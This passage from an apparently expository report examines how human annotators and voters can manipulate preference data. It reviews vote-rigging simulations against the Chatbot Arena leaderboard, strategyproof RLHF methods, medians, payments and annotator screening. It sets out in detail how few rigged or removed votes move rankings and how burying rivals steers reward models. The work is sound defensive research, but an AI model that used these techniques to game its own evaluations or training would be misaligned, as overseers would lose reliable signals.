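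Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, gives examples of several kinds of strategic behaviour in Kiribati and Nauru. According to Fleisig and colleagues' summary of this work, strategic voting and strategic nomination both occurred in Kiribati and were effective. People tried the same strategies in Nauru with much less success, and Fraenkel and Grofman reached the same conclusion in a later study.

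Nauru's scoring helps to explain the difference. With ten candidates, moving a rival from second place to last takes 8 points from the rival under Borda, nearly as much as the 9 points for a first place. Under Nauru's method it takes 0.4 points, less than half the 1 point for a first place. Clones also have less effect under Nauru's method. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, adding one inferior copy of B puts B ahead under Borda. Under Nauru's method, B needs two copies to tie and three to win.

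The formula may not be the whole explanation, though. Kiribati's voters were a few dozen politicians who knew one another and could make deals, while Nauru's were the general public. The two cases show that people manipulate Borda-type elections when they have a stake in the result and know who the rivals are, but they don't provide a rate of manipulation that can be applied to annotators.

### Votes needed to move a model on a leaderboard

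*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works on Chatbot Arena, a public AI leaderboard later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. The platform chooses which two models answer a visitor's prompt and reveals their names only after the vote.

Several groups have used published votes to simulate attacks on the Chatbot Arena ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attacker who votes dishonestly only when the target model seems to be one of the two being compared. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues added simulated votes on every pair to a record of about 1.7 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 votes on 55 models.

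Two other groups asked how small a change to 57,477 existing votes could change which model ranked first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, removed votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed, reversed and added votes.

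| Source | Change to the votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 126 votes on the target | Up 1 place from 129th |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1,246 votes on the target | Up 50 places from 129th |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 votes on any pair | Up about 10 places on average |
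| Fleisig and colleagues | Under 2,000 votes on any pair | Up 2 or 3 places, for many models |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 votes on any pair | Up by as many as 20 places |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 votes removed | New model in first place |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 3 votes reversed, or 9 added | New model in first place |

The first two rows understate how many comparisons the attack needs, because they count only votes on pairs that seem to include the target. Min and colleagues point out that a given model appears in only about 1 percent of pairs, so moving a low-ranked model up one place this way takes more than 10,000 comparisons in total, and moving a high-ranked one takes more than 20,000.

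Votes on pairs that don't include the target also change the ranking, for the same reason that burying works. In Min and colleagues' simulation, 20,000 rigged votes on such pairs raised the target by 5 or 6 places. The target gained about as much when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the pairs. Another 100,000 honest votes arriving at the same time lowered the target by only a place or two.

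A few places on a leaderboard can represent a very small difference in quality. Hays and colleagues note that the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth in only 58 percent of comparisons, an average advantage of less than half a percentage point per place. They also describe a test in which other researchers entered identical copies of a model on the live site, and one copy finished several places above another. Chance alone can therefore produce a gain of two or three places. Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores.

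Voters can also manipulate a leaderboard with honest votes, by choosing prompts that suit their favourite model. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, adding honest votes on prompts in a single language raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such prompts changed some rankings. When they also added ten copies of a helpful third model, one model rose 45 places, although only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places.

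### What it means that two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues removed two votes in which the second-ranked model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and this moved it into first place. They found the two votes by searching the complete record for those whose removal would be most damaging. The votes may have been cast honestly, and no voter could have known in advance that they would matter.

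The result mainly shows how close the top two models were. If a model takes part in 5,000 comparisons and wins about half, its number of wins will vary by about 35 by chance. A lead that two votes can erase is far smaller than that, so the two models were effectively tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that it took 13 times as many changes on average to make one model overtake another by more than the margin of error. Even then, changing fewer than 5 percent of the votes was enough on several datasets. Random changes barely affected the rankings.

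The same fragility appears outside AI. Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams. The most robust human-labelled dataset in their study was MT-bench, for which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its top model meant removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7 percent. They suggest that MT-bench was more robust because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. It also covers only six models, so wider gaps between them could be part of the reason.

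For a leaderboard of web-design models, Huang and colleagues found 18 votes whose removal changed the winner, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179 with their search on a dataset of the same size. Neither search is exhaustive, so both counts are upper limits on the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the winner.

### Defences tested on leaderboards

Simulated defences reduced the gains from rigging but didn't eliminate them. Min and colleagues suspended accounts that kept casting the same vote, which removed 80 percent of the gain from the simplest kind of attack. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns detected some of the other attacks, but lost most of its accuracy once the attacker adapted to it.

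They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the expected result. At the strictest setting, the target still rose 6 or 7 places instead of about 10. The filter also removes honest votes, since honest voters produce upsets too, and the rigging experiment doesn't measure the harm from losing them. The two votes that decided first place in the study by Huang and colleagues are the kind it would discard.

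Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's points to the Bradley–Terry fit by giving more weight to wins by models with strong head-to-head records. With this change, the most a model gained when copies of other models were added fell from 15 places to 8. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change prevents extreme gains but does not reduce small ones. They did not test the change against dishonest voting.

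Hays and colleagues propose a mechanism to limit what developers gain by entering several copies of their own model. It asks each developer to rank its own entries. If the votes put entries in a different order, the mechanism gives those entries the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores well by chance brings no advantage. They prove that the most a developer can gain by entering copies shrinks as one over the square root of the number of votes per pair. A training pipeline has no obvious equivalent, because the sampled responses have no owner who could rank them.

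### From leaderboard votes to training labels

The leaderboard experiments all concern ratings of finished models, and a change in rank matters less in training. If two votes can swap two models, their scores are nearly equal. Two responses with nearly equal rewards get nearly equal multipliers during tuning, whichever is ahead, unless the drift penalty is very weak. Conversely, in the pool with two copies of C, fifty lies left B in first place but greatly reduced its advantage at β = 50. An auditor of a training pipeline should therefore measure changes in reward and in the tuned model's behaviour, because counting places gained would miss a reduction like B's.

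None of these studies looked for people who misreport training labels to steer a model, and this section does not draw on a separate search for such cases. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence that annotators never try this. Even a thorough search would miss cases that developers never noticed.

The arithmetic also applies to paid annotators, because reward models and leaderboards use the same Bradley–Terry fit. Assigning the pairs that annotators compare gives less protection than it seems to, because Arena also chooses which models a visitor sees, and the simulated attackers made progress even when their target never appeared.

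More importantly, each model on Arena takes part in thousands of comparisons, so small distortions accumulate, whereas in many training datasets each response appears only once. An annotator can then target only a type of response and has to rely on the reward model to generalise. The leaderboard studies don't test whether this strategy works.

One paid annotator can also have far more weight than one visitor to a leaderboard. If fifty people split 50,000 comparisons equally, each supplies 2 percent of the labels. In simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, about that share moved many models two or three places. A visitor to Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, would have to cast more than 100,000 votes to supply 2 percent.

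The comparison with paid annotators is weakest on motive. Kiribati's legislators had to live with the president they helped to nominate, and a company can profit from a higher place on a leaderboard. Most paid annotators probably have no comparable stake. I expect carelessness to be more common than strategy among them, but it can also change rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

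People who rate a chatbot's answers while using it are more like Arena's voters than contractors are, because they write their own prompts and can choose which answers to rate. They can also organise, which Green-Armytage assumes in simulations and which would be difficult for fifty contractors who have never met.

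## Limiting what misreporting can achieve

A developer who expects annotators to misreport can change how training combines their labels, or control who labels what and how much each label counts. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues take the first approach, proposing a method that limits how much annotators can gain by lying. They also prove that any method that removes this gain entirely must sometimes choose a very bad policy.

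### How one annotator can spoil a policy

In this model, each of k annotators labels n pairs of responses that the developer selected beforehand. Responses have d known features, such as length or caution, and an annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features. The weights differ between people, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward. A strategic annotator picks a false set of weights and labels every pair as someone with those weights would, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise.

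Suppose the developer estimates each annotator's weights separately and adds up the resulting rewards. One annotator cares only about the first of two features, and another cares only about the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. With honest labels, a wins by 1 to 0.75 and gives each annotator 0.5. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins with 0.75. The first annotator then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

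The damage can be much greater when the lie concerns a feature nobody cares about. Suppose nine annotators put a weight of 1 on the first of three features, and a tenth puts a weight of 1 on the second. The tenth instead reports a weight of 9 on the third feature and none on the others.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | Total, honest labels | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
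| a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 8.9991 | 8.9991 |
| b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 8.9996 |

The lie makes b win, which gives the tenth annotator 0.01 and the other nine nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to prove that a single strategic annotator can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad.

The example depends on adding up fitted strengths of preference, which lets the tenth annotator outweigh the other nine by claiming to feel nine times as strongly as any of them. That claim would have much less effect in a standard Bradley–Terry fit to everyone's labels, because each label counts once however strongly the annotator pretends to feel. The two methods that the researchers prove manipulable, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, both work from separate reward estimates. A developer who replaces pooled training with separate estimates to respect differences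 between people therefore gives each person more room to exaggerate.

### The price of complete protection

A strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited labels. To prove this, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn elections into training problems, with one response for each candidate. Every annotator values their favourite response at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and all others at nearly 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between only two responses.

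A method that follows one annotator can pick a response worth about 1 in total when another is worth almost k. This happens when everyone else ranks that annotator's favourite last and the annotator's second choice first. A method restricted to two responses does badly whenever all the annotators want something else. Randomising between such methods doesn't avoid the problem. If every annotator has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, the mixture hardly ever picks that second choice.

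With twenty annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 5 percent of the best average reward. This is a worst-case limit, and real annotators may agree with each other far more than those in the proof.

### Using medians instead of averages

The researchers' own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better policies. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The method has four steps:

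1. Fit a reward to each annotator's labels separately, which gives an estimate of that person's weights.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the weights that the labels cannot rule out. The radius of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n).
3. Take one point from each annotator's region and find the median weight on every feature. Doing this for all possible points gives a set of possible medians.
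4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The median limits exaggeration because it depends on which side of it each report falls, not on how far away the report is. Suppose five annotators have the following weights on one feature, and the policy raises the feature as far as it can if the combined weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

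| | Weights of the five annotators | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | −3, −1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Second annotator exaggerates | −3, −9, 1, 2, 3 | −1.2 | 1 |

The exaggeration reverses the policy under the mean but has no effect on the median. The second annotator could move the median only by claiming a weight above 1, and that would move it further from what they want.

This argument works only if the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The paper states this assumption as the achievable feature averages filling a hyperrectangle, the many-dimensional version of a rectangle. Choosing one response from a list doesn't meet this assumption. Suppose three annotators value response X at 1, 0.5 and 0.4 and response Y at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, and the developer picks the response with the higher median. Y wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If the first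 annotator claims to value Y at 0, Y's median drops to 0.3 and X wins. Burying can therefore still work under medians when annotators want a particular response to come first, as they do with A, B and C.

Under the hyperrectangle assumption, and with linear rewards and Bradley–Terry labels, the paper proves two bounds. Each holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gain from lying ≤ constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

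loss of average reward ≤ constant · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + constant · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κ is large when an annotator's pairs reveal little about some feature that a policy could change. It has to cover every possible policy, because a lie could steer training towards any of them. In the second bound, κ* covers only the best policy. That bound also holds if annotators follow a strategy that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the other annotators do.

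Noise leaves annotators some incentive to misreport. A person with a slight preference for a feature may by chance produce labels that suggest the opposite, and can reduce that risk by labelling as if the preference were stronger. Quadrupling the number of labels per annotator halves the bound on what an annotator can gain this way.

Because of the k in the second bound, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep that term constant. The term has this factor even when all the annotators have identical tastes.

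The first term in the loss bound needs a further condition, because its proof treats the median as close to the mean once there are enough annotators. That is true if tastes are spread symmetrically but can fail if they are skewed. If 60 percent of annotators put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40 percent put a weight of 4 on it, the mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many annotators there are. The median policy would then minimise a feature that adds to average reward. The property that stops someone from exaggerating also stops a minority, such as the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, from showing that it truly cares more.

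### When pooled training gives no reason to lie

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled training is already close to strategyproof under some conditions. In their setting, each query is a choice between two responses, and the deployed model picks one with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Annotators care about their average utility over all the queries that arise. That utility is again a weighted sum of known features, and each query is as common in training as in deployment.

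Write q(z) for the frequency of query z, μ(z) for the share of labels favouring its first response, and α(z) for the difference between the two responses' features. At the best fit, the model's weights θ satisfy

Σ q(z) · (μ(z) − σ(α(z) · θ)) · α(z) = 0, summed over all queries z.

Multiplying α(z) by an annotator's weights gives how much that annotator prefers the first response. The model's errors on individual queries therefore cancel in each annotator's average utility. This average is exactly what it would be if the developer answered every query by picking an annotator at random and following that person's label.

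The example of the twenty annotators illustrates this if each response has its own feature. Suppose someone values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the three possible pairs arise equally often. The fitted model picks A over B at a rate of 0.517, A over C at 0.683 and B over C at 0.667, which gives this person an average value of 0.592. Picking responses at the raw label shares of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75 gives the same average.

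If annotators always label the response they prefer, training has the same effect as a separate vote on each query. A label for B over C makes B a more likely answer to that query and has no net effect on the annotator's utility from answers to other queries, so choosing the worse response can only hurt the annotator.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that two annotators can put A ahead by burying B, because there the annotators cared only about which response scored highest. In the pool with two copies of C, if the model always gives the best-scoring response, two of the eight annotators who rank A, B, C can change the answer from B to A, which raises their own utility from 0.5 to 1. If the model instead has to choose between the two responses in each pair, the same lies make it choose C over B more often, and each of the two annotators loses about 0.017 on average.

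A system that picks between two drafts is close to the first case, and a chatbot strongly tuned towards the highest reward is close to the second. This also helps explain why burying backfired in the earlier example at β = 1 but worked at β = 10.

The protection weakens when training and deployment differ. If some training pairs never arise in deployment, an annotator who lies about them suffers no direct harm and can still shift the weights that decide other queries. A penalty on the size of the weights also adds an error to the equation above, proportional to the penalty's strength.

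Noisy labels also give annotators an incentive to exaggerate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an annotator whose reward for X is 1 higher than for Y would choose X about 73 percent of the time. Always choosing X gives them more influence, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the annotator when labels are noisy. But it is a mild form of manipulation, since the annotator never labels against their own preference. Most developers would call it careful labelling, although it favours decisive people over hesitant ones.

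### Following one annotator at random

If every annotator supplies the same share of labels on each query, the vote is equivalent to a random dictatorship, a procedure that picks one annotator at random and does what that person wants. This procedure is strategyproof because an annotator's report matters only if that annotator is picked, and in that case an honest report is best. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average results, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to run a lottery for every user.

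Picking one of the twenty annotators at random and choosing their favourite gives A 60 percent of the time, B 35 percent and C 5 percent. Extra copies of C don't change these totals, because they only divide C's 5 percent. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, this lottery achieves 96 percent of the total utility of always choosing A.

In the worst case, the loss has no limit. Suppose ten annotators face two yes-or-no questions. The table gives the value that each annotator places on "yes" compared with "no".

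| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Each of the other nine | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Total | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The best policy answers yes to the first question and no to the second, for a total gain of 1 over tossing a coin. But each individual wants either yes to both or no to both, so whoever the lottery draws, the gain on one question cancels the loss on the other. The earlier limit of 1/k came from an example without negative values. When no response has negative value to anyone, a random dictatorship that gives every annotator an equal chance always achieves at least 1/k of the best possible total, because each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite.

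Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss on four datasets of real choices. They fitted weights to each person's choices and compared an equal-chance random dictatorship with the policy that maximises average utility. The last column shows how often the fitted weights predicted held-out choices in a separate test, which used a subset of participants for some datasets.

| Choices | Utility lost | Average majority | Held-out accuracy |
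|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83 to 17 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 80 to 20 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 76 to 24 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 70 to 30 | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. The figure for trolley problems is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predict choices only slightly better than chance, and fitting errors can look like disagreement. None of the datasets tests strategic behaviour, so the table shows the loss from protection but not the benefit. In this setting, though, a developer who pools decisive labels from annotators with equal shares of every query already incurs that loss.

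### Assigning pairs and capping labels

The platform can also limit misreporting by assigning pairs at random, so that annotators can't seek out the comparisons where a lie helps most. In the pool with two copies of C and 1,000 labels per pair, just over 100 false labels on comparisons between B and a copy of C put A ahead. An annotator who could choose their own pairs would need just over 100 comparisons to supply them. Under random assignment, only a third of comparisons are of this kind, so the same annotator would need about 300.

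Random assignment also gives everyone roughly the same share of every query, as the equivalence with random dictatorship requires. People can still lie about the pairs they receive or skip inconvenient ones. Requiring an answer to every pair prevents skipping, but it forces people to choose when they have no opinion. The main drawback of random assignment is that a platform can't send medical questions to doctors. It can lessen this problem by letting doctors label all the medical questions and randomising the pairs among them. None of this is possible with ordinary user feedback, because people write their own prompts.

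Capping the number of labels per person prevents one prolific annotator from deciding the result. If twenty people share the 6,000 labels equally, each labels about 100 pairs that compare B with a copy of C, and two of them have to lie to put A ahead. If a cap of 60 labels spreads the work over 100 people, each labels about 20 such pairs, and six have to lie. Before rounding up to whole people, the required fraction of the workforce is just over 5 percent in both cases. A cap therefore makes a conspiracy harder to organise but does not protect against an attitude that 6 percent of annotators share. For user feedback, a cap also requires some way to stop one person from opening several accounts.

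With a cap, the developer learns less about each person. Reducing labels per annotator from 300 to 60 multiplies the bound on gains under the median method by at least 2.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues used Community Alignment data in which 2,387 annotators supplied an average of 57 comparisons each, and they described responses by 15 features. With those numbers, k · √(d/n) exceeds 1,200, so the loss bound is too loose to be useful. Collecting a few labels from each of many people works well for pooled training, but it is a poor fit for methods that estimate each person's preferences.

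### Paying for honest labels

Payments can make misreporting unprofitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work on such payments, including a 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues on fine-tuning with several reward models, and say that much of it extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. This mechanism chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others.

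Suppose the twenty annotators value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, so A beats B 12 to 11.5. One of the seven who rank B first claims to value it at 2, which makes B win 12.5 to 12. The other nineteen value A at 12 in total and B at 10.5, so the charge for changing the winner is 1.5, which is more than the 1 that the annotator gains.

The charge fails when a group of annotators misreports together. If two annotators each claim to value B at 3, B wins by 15.5 to 12. B would still win if either report were removed, so neither annotator pays anything. Charges also require annotators to express their preferences in money, which gives wealthier people more say. In the Pell Grant example, the students with the most at stake would be the least able to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

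Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so the developer doesn't need to know the right answer. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) applies this to comparisons, basing each payment on three reports. When an annotator compares A with B, two others compare C with B and C with A. Someone who finds A better than B should expect C to do better against B than against A. The annotator earns a bonus for matching the answer about C and B, meaning both choose the first response or both choose the second, and pays a penalty for matching the answer about C and A. Under the paper's assumptions, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. The researchers tested their mechanisms on existing data about sushi preferences and data from the music site Last.fm.

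The assumptions include a form of transitivity that real disagreement can violate. The usual version requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent. The twenty annotators violate this condition because B beats C at a rate of 0.75 but A beats C at only 0.60. Since C beats B at 0.25 and A at 0.40, an annotator who knows these rates expects to lose 0.15 by choosing A over B and to earn 0.15 by choosing B over A. The payment therefore encourages everyone to choose B over A, including those who prefer A.

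People can also learn to exploit such payments. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and saw what they could earn. They soon coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more. The survey also describes evidence that people report more truthfully when nobody pays them for it. *Carrot and Stick* addresses the problem of dishonest equilibria that pay more than honest ones, but in any such scheme the payment must also exceed what an annotator expects to gain from changing the model.

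### Weighting annotators by quality

A developer can give good labels more weight instead of paying for them. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Hao and Duan that collects labels from one annotator after another, combines them in a weighted average and shifts weight towards the most accurate annotators. The method assumes that annotators want to influence the estimated reward, but strategic annotators usually care about how the model eventually behaves.

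Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive ordinary users are. They show each user two responses from different models, one of which people generally prefer. If the population chooses the better model at a rate μ, they assume that a user with attentiveness η chooses it at the rate

1/2 + η · (μ − 1/2),

where η runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. They then train only on labels from users whose estimated attentiveness is high enough.

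This filter removes careless labels, but it can miss manipulation and penalise honest disagreement. Suppose μ is 0.70. An otherwise attentive user who falsifies a random tenth of their labels chooses the better model 66 percent of the time, so their estimated attentiveness is 0.8. A user who sincerely prefers the other model's style and chooses that model 70 percent of the time gets an estimate of zero, the same as someone who clicks at random.

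The estimates also depend heavily on μ. A rate of 0.60 could come from a fully attentive user if μ is 0.60, or from a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest finding μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of samples. With 50 samples and a true rate of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.07, which is most of the 0.10 difference from chance that the method relies on.

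Quality weights can also give annotators a new reason to lie. The guarantee for random dictatorship holds only if the developer sets each annotator's weight without using that person's reports. If annotators gain weight by agreeing with others, an annotator can follow the majority on pairs they don't care about and use the extra weight on pairs they do.

### What screening removes

Dropping annotators altogether is riskier still, because it changes whose preferences count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The typical annotator gave ratings at least 15 points apart on 37 percent of their pairs of similar prompts, so the behaviour is normal and not limited to a few bad workers.

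Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, so filtering shifts the results toward harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model, so the reversals can't be counted as corrections. Part of that difference in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

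Consistency is also a poor test for strategic annotators. An annotator who buries B every time it appears with C is consistent, while an honest annotator who finds the two hard to compare may not be. In the pool with two copies of C, B leads A by 38 points to 36. Removing one honest annotator who ranks B, C, A cuts B's total to 35 and puts A ahead. Without that removal, two strategic annotators would have had to lie to put A ahead.

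Removing everyone whose ballots look strategic causes a different error. If two of the eight annotators who rank A, B, C bury B by reporting A, C, B, dropping everyone who reports that ranking also removes the four who sincerely hold it. B then leads by 34 points to 18, which makes a close contest look like a clear win. A developer who screens ballots should therefore fix the rule before seeing which response it favours, and publish the result with and without the excluded labels.

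### Whether correcting for duplicates also limits burying

If a fraction f of annotators always choose C over B against their own preference, B's score falls by f times C's total share of the pool. Any remedy that reduces C's share therefore also reduces how much these annotators can lower B's score. A fixed number of false labels has a different effect, because a manipulator can concentrate them on the pair with the most weight. The table compares these two kinds of misreporting for C and one paraphrase, with 1,000 labels on each pair and the weights from the earlier example with responses on a square.

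| Treatment of C and its paraphrase | C's total share | B's loss if two of twenty annotators always bury it | B's loss from 100 false labels on one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every response | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| Nearest share of the square | 0.420 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Balls of radius 0.3 | 0.377 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Equal weight for every cluster | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Merging, with one version's labels discarded | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

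Nearest-share weighting limits annotators who always lie but makes 100 well-placed lies more effective, because the paraphrase receives almost all of C's weight. Merging has the same drawback if the developer discards labels. Averaging the labels of both versions or collecting the full number of labels on a balanced pool avoids this problem.

Rules that ignore duplicates prevent copies from multiplying the effect of a lie, but annotators can still sometimes gain by lying. None of the twenty annotators can gain under the maximal lottery, for the same reason as under majority verdicts. In the earlier cycle of a, b and c, however, some annotators can. The lottery gives a and c about 42 percent each and b about 15 percent. Suppose an eighth of those who rank a first, b second and c third falsely choose b over a. The margin of a over b drops from 0.28 to 0.18, which lowers c to 32 percent and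 raises a to 50 percent. If they value a, b and c at 1, 0.5 and 0, their average utility rises from 0.50 to 0.59.

A developer can measure the remaining incentive to misreport by searching for the lie that benefits annotators most under the whole procedure, including its caps, weights and duplicate corrections. An and Du describe the same approach for auctions run by neural networks, where researchers call the largest gain from misreporting "regret". They warn that a weak search underestimates regret, so a mechanism can look safe in training and fail against a better attack. A search limited to burying would miss the lie just described, in which annotators vote against their own favourite.
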